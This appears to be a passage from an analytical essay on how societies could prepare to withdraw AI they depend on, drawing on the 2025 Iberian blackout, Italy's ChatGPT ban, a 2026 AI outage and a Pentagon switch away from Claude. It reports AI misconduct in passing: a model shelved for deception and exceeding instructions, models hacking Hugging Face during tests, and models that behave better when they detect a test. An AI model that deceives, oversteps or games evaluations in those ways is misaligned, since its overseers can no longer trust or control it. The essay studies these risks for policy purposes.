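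German companies could also still look for substitutes. Their purchasing managers knew the market, prices showed where gas was most valuable, and traders rerouted tankers within weeks. If AI had been doing this work, its withdrawal would have both created the shortages and removed the usual way of dealing with them. The Soviet case is therefore a better guide to an economy that had handed its coordination over to AI, and the German case to one that used AI mainly as another input.

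### Starting again after a stop

An economy that slows down can adjust, but some systems are hard to restart once they stop completely because they need their own output to run. Most power stations, for example, need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can generate any. North Korea's coal mines, power stations and railways depended on one another in a similar way.

On 28 April 2025, shortly after half past twelve, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal failed within seconds. Engineers had to carry out a black start. They began with hydroelectric and other stations that could start without outside power, and used each one to supply a small area. They then added customers gradually, because adding too many at once could have shut the area down again, and finally joined the areas together. France and Morocco also sent power across their borders. In Portugal, earlier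 attempts to start two stations failed, and they began running only hours after the grid went down.

After the blackout, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 15 and a half, according to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains, and many mobile phones lost service as the batteries at the masts ran down. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, including some from generator fumes and one from a fire started by a candle. Hospitals kept running on emergency generators. Spain's main employers' association estimated the cost at €1.6 billion, or about 0.1% of a year's output.

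Two modern countries lost almost all their electricity at once and had it back by the next morning, which counts against the idea that a complete stop must lead to collapse. The harm was small mainly because the stop was short. If the restart had taken a week, many of the backup batteries and generators would have run out. Restarting would also have become harder each day, because engineers need telephones to coordinate a black start and charged batteries to operate switches at substations.

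Withdrawing AI wouldn't necessarily stop the grid. If it did, engineers would face a harder task than those in Spain, who were restoring a system that had worked that morning. Without the AI, the engineers restarting the grid would have to use a form of control they might never have used at full scale. If the AI had also kept the only current record of which lines were safe to switch on, they would have to inspect the lines first.

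The black start succeeded partly because the grid, like Hora's watches, was made of parts that could hold together on their own. A hydroelectric station and the towns around it could run as a separate unit until the rest was ready. An AI-run grid could keep that ability if its operators kept stations that can start without outside power and staff who can balance a small area by hand. A port that could unload one ship without its scheduling system, or a hospital that could open one ward, would also have a place to start recovering.

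## What has happened when AI was withdrawn or failed

People have sometimes had to manage without AI services they had been using. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, three of the largest AI services failed on the same morning in September 2026, and the US Defense Department stopped using Claude during 2026. None of this happened because an AI had deceived its operators or escaped their control.

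| | Italy's ChatGPT ban | September 2026 outage | US Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lost | One chatbot, in one country | Much of three companies' AI | One company's models, in one department |
| How long | About four weeks | Two to four hours | Indefinitely, after a changeover of more than six months |
| What they could use instead | Other coding tools, or ChatGPT through a foreign connection | Other AI services, or waiting | Rival companies' models |
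| Harm | Between no clear effect and a 6.4% fall in coding activity | Lost working time, not measured | Delay and disruption, not measured |

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, four months after OpenAI released it. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing so much personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

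Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, and could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

Because the ban was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, economists could treat it as an experiment. Three studies used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each compared how activity changed in Italy with how it changed in nearby countries over the same days.

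*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, and then recovered.

That 50% refers only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The margin of error includes both a 10% fall and a 90% fall. There was no clear change in these developers' total activity, or on any measure for developers who listed no organisation.

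The result could easily be due to chance. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures on two groups of developers for those two days, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if the ban had done nothing.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work also rose.

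Beginners did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because it was much less reliable then. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who spent the morning debugging a wrong answer might well have been better off without it. Beginners would probably benefit less from losing today's models, which are far more capable.

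Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a clearer loss. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the four-week ban, during it and for four weeks afterwards. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to change other people's code. This total fell by 6.4% when Italians lost ChatGPT, equivalent to a little more than one day's work over four weeks. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

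### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. In their later paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a developer had done a given kind of work on a given day, not how much. If a programmer saved 18 changes a day instead of 20, this measure would show no effect, while Bonabi and colleagues' measure would show a fall of 10%.

The length of the studies also matters, because four days is long enough to notice that a tool is missing but too short to see a project fall behind. A developer who got ChatGPT's help with a design on Friday could spend the next week writing the code without it. Bonabi and colleagues make a similar point, noting that software is built in cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback.

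But a longer study also leaves more time for other things to change. For example, Italy and Portugal had a public holiday on 25 April and France did not. One working day in four weeks is about 5%, so the holiday could account for some of the 6.4%, although French school holidays in April would have had the opposite effect.

The two larger studies also disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners gained the most productivity from having it. Both could be right if beginners got more done at first because they no longer received misleading answers, then got stuck more often as the weeks went by. The gain that Kreitmeir and Raschky found was already shrinking after two days. Four weeks of evidence is more useful than four days for judging how a society would cope with a lasting loss.

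All three studies may understate how much ChatGPT helped the people who lost access to it, because many Italians never used it and others got around the ban. If 40% of the developers had been using ChatGPT and half of those kept using it through a VPN, only 20% would have lost access. Their productivity would have had to fall by 32% for the average to fall by 6.4%.

Nobody knows what share of programmers got round Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs and use of Tor, a network for browsing anonymously, rose in Italy after the ban. They suspected that developers had lost time getting round the ban rather than doing without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs and rival models are unlikely to have changed their results much. The rise in searches could be consistent with that view, because it doesn't show how many programmers succeeded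 in getting round the ban.

In this case, evasion harmed only the regulator. If a government withdrew an AI because it was dangerous, the same evasion would reduce the economic loss but defeat the purpose of the withdrawal.

Even a fall of 32% would be weak evidence of lost skills, because Italian developers had learned to program without ChatGPT and had used it for four months at most. The ban tested whether they could return to the way they had worked a few months earlier.

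### Three AI services fail on the same morning

By September 2026 many more people relied on AI at work. On the morning of Thursday 3 September, American time, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI, all had trouble at once. News organisations and monitoring services collected the times from the companies' status pages and statements:

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
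|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

The sources differ on some of these times. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts the end of OpenAI's trouble 40 minutes earlier. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status entries, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) both give the later time.

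Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, though people did not necessarily lose access to all of them for that long. OpenAI applied a fix at 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), but its services had another period of errors later.

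Claude never failed completely. Its smaller Haiku model seemed to work throughout, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down for thousands of users right now*. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that by 15:25 only Claude's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still producing errors, so the worst of the overlap between the outages may have lasted little more than half an hour.

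Reports also differ on whether Google's Gemini failed. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report, describes a brief Gemini failure between 14:45 and 15:15 UTC. 9to5Google noted a spike in user complaints but no official outage. That half hour almost exactly matches the time between the start of OpenAI's routing error and its first fix. People who had just lost access to ChatGPT may have crowded onto Gemini and slowed it down, or some may have blamed the wrong service. Either seems likelier than a separate fault at Google during the same half hour.

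### Whether the failures had a common cause

If the three services failed for the same reason, companies that use one as a backup for another have less protection than they think. The earliest theory was that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, caused the failures. 9to5Google suggested this because all three companies use Azure and complaints about it had also risen, and the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi repeated it. But ITPro found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, also denied having problems.

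A link between Grok and Claude is more plausible. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic rents computing from the same group. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis. Claude and Grok also ran into trouble within seven minutes of each other. But Anthropic has not confirmed a connection. It also rents computing elsewhere, which might explain how most of its models recovered more than an hour and a half before Grok.

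OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, and the routing error seems to have been a separate fault. Some users suggested that people switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI has not said so.

A coincidence is easier to believe if the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause. Suppose each of the three services failed at random for three hours once a fortnight. All three would be down together only about once in 160 years. But if two of them always failed together, the third would be down at the same time by chance about once every two years. These failure rates are invented, but they suggest that the most likely explanation is one shared fault and one unrelated failure that happened to coincide, possibly made worse by users switching services.

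This would make the outage a small example of how a loss can spread between companies that seem independent. Anthropic and SpaceXAI are rivals with different models, yet both may have depended on the same data centre. A customer who had paid for Grok as a backup for Claude could not have known whether it would work that morning.

### What stopped and what didn't

The interruptions mostly affected programmers and office workers. 9to5Google reported that Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, went down because Claude and Grok had gone down. Claude's website, its coding tool and the API that other software uses to reach it all produced errors. After the fix, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones again.

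Duke University's IT office reported problems with both Claude and OpenAI's services. According to its incident log, *AI* (Duke OIT, 2026), the office did not confirm that OpenAI's services were working again until 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had declared the problem solved. Most of the delay was due to caution, since the first signs of recovery had appeared much earlier.

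Almost anything people do with a chatbot can wait a few hours, so it is not very surprising that the world did not stop during the outage, though Monitor's report calls it surprising. A programmer who loses three hours on Thursday can fix the bug on Friday. The outage tested the reserve, because people could let work pile up for a morning, but it hardly tested fallback capacity. People also expected the services to come back, and a company will not retrain its staff, hire clerks or rewrite its software for an outage that will probably last only a few hours.

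Some substitutes also kept working. Users of Perplexity, an AI search service, reported no trouble, according to Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*. A student could open a different website in seconds, but Ticong points out that software tied to one company's models can switch automatically only if somebody has set that up beforehand. A business whose ordering system called Claude directly might have had to wait for an engineer.

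The outage lasted a single morning, so nobody learned which tasks people could still do without AI. A week-long outage would have been a better test, because by the third day some companies would have run out of work that could wait, and their managers would have found out.

### The Defense Department gives up Claude

The US Defense Department's removal of Claude was more like a real withdrawal, because the government meant it to last. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of the military's contract, the department was ordered to stop using Claude within six months. Some users resisted. Systems that had run on Claude had to be recertified before they could run on another model, and rival companies' models took over the work. The department missed the deadline but had reportedly stopped using Claude by October.

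The department was very well funded and had six months' warning and several willing suppliers, but it still finished late. Rivals could supply other AI, so the department probably needed the time to get replacements approved and persuade people to use them. A government could waive certification in an emergency, but that would put barely tested software into military systems, which could be worse than a delay.

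The users' resistance is a very mild version of the civil war in Butler's *Erewhon*. They had no veto and could expect a replacement model. People who expected nothing in return would have much more reason to resist.

The dispute also affected the supplier, Anthropic, which named the Pentagon among the risks to its business when it filed to go public in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

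The department was disputing one company's contract terms, not its AI's behavior, so it could keep running Claude for months while it arranged replacements, and it could consider rival models immediately. If inspectors had found Claude falsifying intelligence reports, every extra month of use would have added to the damage, and the department would have had to check whether the rival models did the same before relying on them.

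### From one supplier to all of them

When AI companies can stand in for one another, the harm from a larger withdrawal can't be estimated by multiplying the harm in these cases. Losing one company's AI may do little damage because its users can switch to another's, so losing five companies' AI could do more than five times as much.

If five AI companies each did 20% of a country's AI work and had enough computing to do 25%, the government could withdraw one company's models and the other four could still do all the work. Withdrawing two would leave enough computing for 75% of the work, withdrawing four enough for 25%, and withdrawing all five none. An economist who studied the first withdrawal might correctly find almost no loss of output. The economist could learn from this how easily one company's AI can replace another's, but not how well people could replace all of it.

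The Defense Department's experience belongs with that first withdrawal. The September outage went further because three large suppliers had trouble at the same time, but it was too short to show what would have happened next. Italy's ban lasted longer, but developers kept Copilot and, in many cases, probably ChatGPT too. These cases mainly show that people can easily replace one AI service with another. They provide almost no evidence of how easily human work could replace AI.

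That gap matters little if users only have to change supplier. It matters a great deal if all frontier models go out of use, because no country has had to manage without them since AI became common at work. A useful test would last as long as Italy's ban, be as broad as the September outage, and involve people who had used AI for years.

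## Deciding on a withdrawal and preparing for it

A government might have to decide whether to withdraw its AI long before anyone has run such a test. It would have to compare rough estimates of the harm the AI might do if it stayed in use and the harm of losing it.

Let p be the chance that the AI causes a catastrophe if it stays, L the loss from that catastrophe, r the share of the risk that withdrawal removes, and C the cost of withdrawal. Withdrawing is worthwhile when

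p × L × r > C.

The more a society depends on its AI, the higher the risk of catastrophe must be to justify withdrawal. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and withdrawal would remove all of the risk, a withdrawal that does 2 units of harm is justified once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%, and one that does 30 units is justified only above 30%. At a 10% chance, a society that could manage without its AI should therefore switch it off, while one that relies on it heavily should keep it running, even though the AI is equally dangerous in both.

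The probability of catastrophe needed to justify withdrawal rises further if withdrawal removes only part of the risk, for instance because other countries keep running the same model. If half the risk remains, the two thresholds double to 4% and 60%, and withdrawal at a cost of 60 would not be worthwhile even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain.

The units are arbitrary, and nobody can calculate p for an AI that has started deceiving its operators. That uncertainty matters less when withdrawal does little harm. If one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another at 50%, they will disagree about a withdrawal that does 30 units of harm, but both should recommend one that does 2.

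We can use the same rule to estimate what preparing is worth. Suppose preparations would reduce the loss caused by a fully effective withdrawal from 30 to 10, and inspectors then find a 20% chance of catastrophe. An unprepared government would keep the AI and face an expected loss of 20, whereas a prepared one would withdraw it and lose 10. If the chance of such a discovery is one in five, the preparations are worth 2 for that reason alone.

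### Recoverable and permanent losses

Withdrawal could itself cause a collapse, so any estimate of its harm has to include that possibility. How much harm a collapse would add depends on whether people could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki treat three outcomes as permanent: human extinction, a collapse that ends any prospect of a viable civilisation, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They don't require a recovery to restore today's institutions or technology.

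Suppose withdrawing an AI does 5 units of harm even if it goes well, and has a 10% chance of causing a collapse. If we count a recoverable collapse as 40 units, the expected harm is 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9. If we count it as 100, the same as a permanent loss, the expected harm rises to 15. A government facing a 12% chance of permanent catastrophe from keeping the AI, which is an expected harm of 12, would then keep an AI that it ought to withdraw.

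Some people would rate a permanent loss as far worse than 100, because it also affects everybody who might have lived later. If they put it at 1,000, a withdrawal with an expected loss of 9 is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.9%. But a collapse caused by the withdrawal might be permanent too. If one in five such collapses were, the expected loss would rise to about 28 and the threshold to 2.8%. So anybody who cares most about permanent losses also has a strong reason to make sure people could recover from a withdrawal that went badly.

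### Why withdrawal gets more expensive

The loss could be permanent even if the AI never causes a sudden disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in each. The pressures they describe would also make AI steadily harder to give up.

A company that requires human oversight of every decision may lose business to rivals that don't. Companies can copy a trained AI for the price of computing, whereas a new engineer needs years of training. They must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for employees, but they have few comparable obligations for AI.

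Kulveit and colleagues call another of these pressures "anticipatory disinvestment". People stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so fallback capacity can shrink before AI has replaced anyone. A student who thinks AI will be reading all medical scans in ten years may decide not to become a radiologist. If enough students decide the same, hospitals will run short of radiologists and have to buy the AI even if they would have preferred to hire people.

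Governments have their own reasons to adopt AI, including rivalry with other states and the prospect of officials who never take bribes or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Such a state would also struggle to pay for a withdrawal, because it would lose much of its income just when it had to hire clerks and buy food.

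Kulveit and colleagues infer all this from incentives and don't measure how fast dependence is growing. Jackson argues that there is also an incentive in the opposite direction, because companies and countries that cope well with AI accidents will gain an advantage over those that don't. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI late but keeps its accident costs 5% lower eventually overtakes the country that adopted it first.

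The figures in that illustration are invented, and the advantage builds up because accidents keep happening. A company that prepared for a complete withdrawal, however, would pay every year for protection it might never need. Jackson also recalls a worry after the September 2001 terrorist attacks that businesses would not pay to protect themselves if failures could still reach them through less careful businesses. Competition will probably encourage companies to guard against a chatbot that deletes their files, but not against losing all their AI at once.

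Voters may resist as well. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. As AI spreads through the economy, the army and daily life, people can more easily see what they would lose by restraining it. They would immediately notice losing an AI that managed their medicines, but they would never see the catastrophe that its removal had prevented.

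Barnett classes this dependence as difficult to reverse. He lists the influence of AI companies among the problems it makes worse, and that influence in turn makes the dependence worse. He is writing mainly about limits on developing new AI, which would let people keep the systems they already had. Taking those systems away would presumably be even less popular.

### Stopping a model before anyone depends on it

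A model is much easier to stop when nobody outside the company is using it, as OpenAI showed in September 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for instructions.

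When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers still had GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, launched the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). They lost only the improvements they would have had from October, and no hospital had to cancel an operation. Because the cancellation caused so little disruption, even a small chance that the model would do serious harm would justify it.

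OpenAI had also held back earlier. In August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

But a company can only hold back a model for faults it finds before release. If the company had discovered the deception a year after release, thousands of businesses might already have built their work around the model. A company can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to sell it, so shelving this one did not necessarily end its use.

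Barnett would have governments step in even earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous model. Under the plan he describes, countries would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power and inspect one another's data centres. Ideally, people could keep using existing AI, which would make the ban less disruptive, both politically and materially. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so it would be much easier to prevent its training than to stop everyone using it later.

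This plan works only if the AI already in use is safe. Once a dangerous model exists, a country can't prove to others that it has deleted every copy. The largest publicly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training normally leaves copies on many machines. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, Barnett says, they might as a last resort switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. That would be the widest kind of withdrawal, with all of its drawbacks.

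Barnett recommends acting early, because nobody knows how to recognise the point after which restraint becomes impossible. But the International AI Safety Report, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of a proposed AI law, says that measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could make it too late to act.

Mistakes also do less harm early on. If a government needlessly stopped ten models and each mistake meant a loss of 2, it would lose 20, less than the 30 it would lose from a single later withdrawal. But the 2 would have to include everything people missed by not having the model, and the loss could be far greater if the government banned an AI that would have found new medicines.

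### Listing what has to keep running

The cheapest way to prepare to give up AI that people already depend on is for each hospital, water company and food distributor to list which of its functions can't stop, how long the others can wait, and which AI systems each function uses. This might take a few employees several weeks a year.

The list will be wrong if a company doesn't know what its suppliers use. A water company might correctly report that it has no AI in its pumping stations, while the firm that delivers its chlorine uses AI to plan every route. Managers also have a reason to call every system essential, because doing so protects their budgets. Switching systems off briefly, one at a time, would catch some of both errors. Jackson suggests that emergency managers keep track of where AI is in use, as they already do with sites that hold hazardous materials.

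California nearly required AI companies to consider such dependence. The legislature passed the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), but the governor vetoed it. The act would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down promptly. The developer would also have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when shutting it down.

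That duty is sensible, but a developer would struggle to fulfil it alone. If a waterworks uses a model through software bought from another company, the model's developer may not know that the waterworks uses it. A similar law would work better if operators of essential services had to report which models they relied on.

### An older model and people in practice

Once operators know what has to continue, they need another way to do it. Keeping an older or rival model ready need not take many extra chips, because the machines that ran the withdrawn model could run its replacement. The main expense is upkeep. Engineers have to keep the old model working with current records and software, fix its security flaws, and check from time to time that it can still do the job. Jackson acknowledges that fallbacks are less efficient and that maintaining them alongside AI has real costs, but he gives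 no figures.

Preparation for a withdrawal is most likely to fail through neglect. The US Defense Department needed more than six months to replace Claude even with willing suppliers, and a hospital could not wait that long to replace a system that works out drug doses. A customised copy of the main model would be a poor backup. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown included modified copies under the developer's control, so the hospital could have lost its main system and its backup together.

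People are a more independent fallback, but keeping them in practice can take a lot of staff time. If 100 tasks each take a person an hour without AI and six minutes with it, doing them all with AI takes 10 hours. Doing just five of them unaided raises the total to 14.5 hours, a 45% increase that few companies would accept voluntarily.

The expense falls sharply if people practise only the essential tasks. If ten of the 100 tasks are essential and staff do 5% of the work on those by hand, the total expense rises by only 4.5%.

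Practice fails if it is too rare or too easy. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of their tasks unaided still lost most of their ability, though those figures are unreliable. An engineer who takes manual control only when conditions are calm will probably not be ready for a flood. If the same few veterans always volunteer, the skill will also be lost when they retire. A company could avoid these last two problems by giving trainees some of the difficult cases, with the AI ready to step in.

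SB 1047's shutdown clause would not have helped hospitals and water companies stay in practice at working without AI, because it put duties on AI developers, not on the organisations that used their models. Those organisations might need a legal requirement or a subsidy to stay in practice, since much of the benefit goes to the public.

### Reserves and rehearsals

Practice and reserves can partly replace each other. If people can handle more of the essential work when the AI is withdrawn, less of it piles up, so a service that trains its staff well can manage with a much smaller reserve.

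Holding a reserve ties up money and space. A pharmacy chain that keeps 60 days of insulin instead of 10 has to buy more refrigerators and rotate its stock before it expires. Reserves also tend to shrink in good years, when a finance minister can sell grain that nobody seems to need, or a company can assume the state is storing enough for everyone. Even a large stock may run out quickly if people rush to buy it, so a government needs a rationing plan that works without AI.

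Households can hold reserves too. Jackson suggests that anyone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a separate account that the agent can't reach, so they could still pay their bills if the agent emptied or locked the main one.

Rehearsals show whether the preparations work. In a country with 250 working days a year, a day without AI would reduce annual output by at most about 0.4%, and by much less if most businesses kept going. The larger danger is that somebody gets hurt, so hospitals would need to keep the AI on standby during the rehearsal.

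A rehearsal is easy to pass if everybody knows the date, because staff can finish urgent work the day before and leave the rest until the day after. That tests only how long the work can wait. Unannounced, week-long tests in a few randomly chosen places would reveal more. Some should start from a complete stop, since restarting a power grid poses different problems from keeping one running.

Rehearsals would also give the government a better estimate of C. Otherwise it would have to rely on companies that might exaggerate the cost of withdrawal, as German industry did before it lost Russian gas.

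Officials have rehearsed related decisions, but only in tabletop exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted completely different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought that existing capabilities would be too weak. They wanted faster ways to analyse the attack, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. This kind of exercise can reveal that officials lack a plan, but it doesn't test whether services such as a waterworks would keep running.

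### Withdrawing in stages

With the other preparations in place, operators could remove the AI from one kind of work at a time, starting where removal prevents the most harm for the least loss. The table divides a 20% chance of catastrophe among four uses of AI, again valuing the catastrophe at 100. All the figures are invented.

| Use of AI | Share of the risk | Benefit of stopping | Cost of stopping |
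|---|---|---|---|
| Research to build more capable AI | 40% | 8 | 2 |
| Controlling the power grid | 30% | 6 | 12 |
| Planning deliveries | 20% | 4 | 6 |
| Advertising and office paperwork | 10% | 2 | 1 |

Removing the AI from everything at once would have a cost of 21 and a benefit of 20, so a government that considered only a complete withdrawal would keep using the AI everywhere. It would do better to stop using the AI for research and paperwork immediately, for a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3. Removing the AI from the grid would also be worthwhile if the grid company had kept enough trained operators to lower the cost of doing so from 12 to 5. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, every use in the table would be worth stopping.

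The risks of different uses can be connected, so removing the AI from one of them might achieve less than the table suggests. For example, an AI that still plans deliveries might find a way back into the power grid. A government could also become reluctant to continue partway through the withdrawal. If the AI behaved perfectly after losing its most dangerous uses, officials would not know whether the fault had gone or the AI was hiding it.

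Working in stages also requires being able to switch off one system without switching off the rest. Jackson warns that a data centre may run AI for many customers at once, so operators could struggle to find the system causing harm and might have to shut down the whole building. He recommends investing in ways to identify and stop a single system. He also advises state and local governments to check whether they have the legal authority to cut a data centre's power. Officials can clearly do so if the building is on fire, but the law may be less clear if they only suspect that an AI inside is disrupting the local grid.

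In July 2026, two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring, then resumed work in stages. It began with smaller work under stricter controls and did not restart a large training run until 28 August, after meeting new requirements. OpenAI could wait because no outside customers depended on that training. A hospital's AI system would be harder to pause, but its operators could also restart it in stages, beginning with the tasks that could do the least damage.

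### If there is no time for stages

A misbehaving AI might be too dangerous to leave running while people withdraw it gradually. Whether to withdraw it in stages depends on how high the risk of disaster is each month. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 100, an abrupt withdrawal a loss of 30, and a staged withdrawal over six months a loss of 12. If the risk falls steadily as the stages proceed, it averages half its starting level. A starting risk of 1% a month then adds an expected loss of about 3 to the staged plan, for a total of 15, which is much better than 30. At about 6% a month the two plans are roughly equal, and above that the government should switch everything off at once.

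Most of the preparations, such as trained staff, full warehouses and a tested backup, would also reduce the harm of an abrupt withdrawal. Operators could follow the same order of stages in hours instead of months, disconnecting the AI from power stations and weapons before disconnecting it from payroll. Jackson points out that most such measures don't depend on knowing who or what caused the trouble, so officials could begin while still arguing about China.

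SB 1047 would have made developers describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. That could save days of argument, though a developer could write the conditions so narrowly that they never applied. The shutdown would also have covered only copies that the developer controlled, so stolen copies would have kept running.

If a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be much worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, finds that extreme emergency measures, such as shutting down the internet, would be unreliable and would badly damage the systems people depend on. In the decision rule, these measures have a low r and a very high C. Preparations make an early withdrawal easier to accept, but they do little for a government that waits until only such measures are left.

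### If the substitutes share the fault

A backup model may have the same flaw as the one it replaces. An OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, and MacRumors (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had found similar behaviour in their own models by early August. At least some of these incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so the tests may partly explain the similarity. Still, a government that found one company's AI breaking into other systems would have good reason to suspect other companies' models too.

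This possibility makes withdrawal more harmful than it looks. If switching to a rival's model would do 2 units of harm and having no AI to switch to would do 30, a 50% chance that the rival's model shares the fault brings the expected harm to 16. A government that assumed the switch would work would be preparing for an eighth of that. Testing the rival's model for the same fault beforehand would help, but a test for deception may miss it, particularly if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

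An older model may be acceptable even if it is no more honest. A deceptive AI that can schedule operations but can't write working attack software is less dangerous than one that can do both. Operators could reduce the danger further by letting the older model only recommend actions and requiring a person to carry them out. This would get less work done, but operators need only enough to cover the essential load.

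Operators should also keep some fallback that contains no AI, such as ordinary scheduling software, printed instructions and people who know how to use them. These have faults too, but they wouldn't share a flaw common to every AI model on the market. Since they are slow, a country would have to reserve them for the functions at the top of its list.
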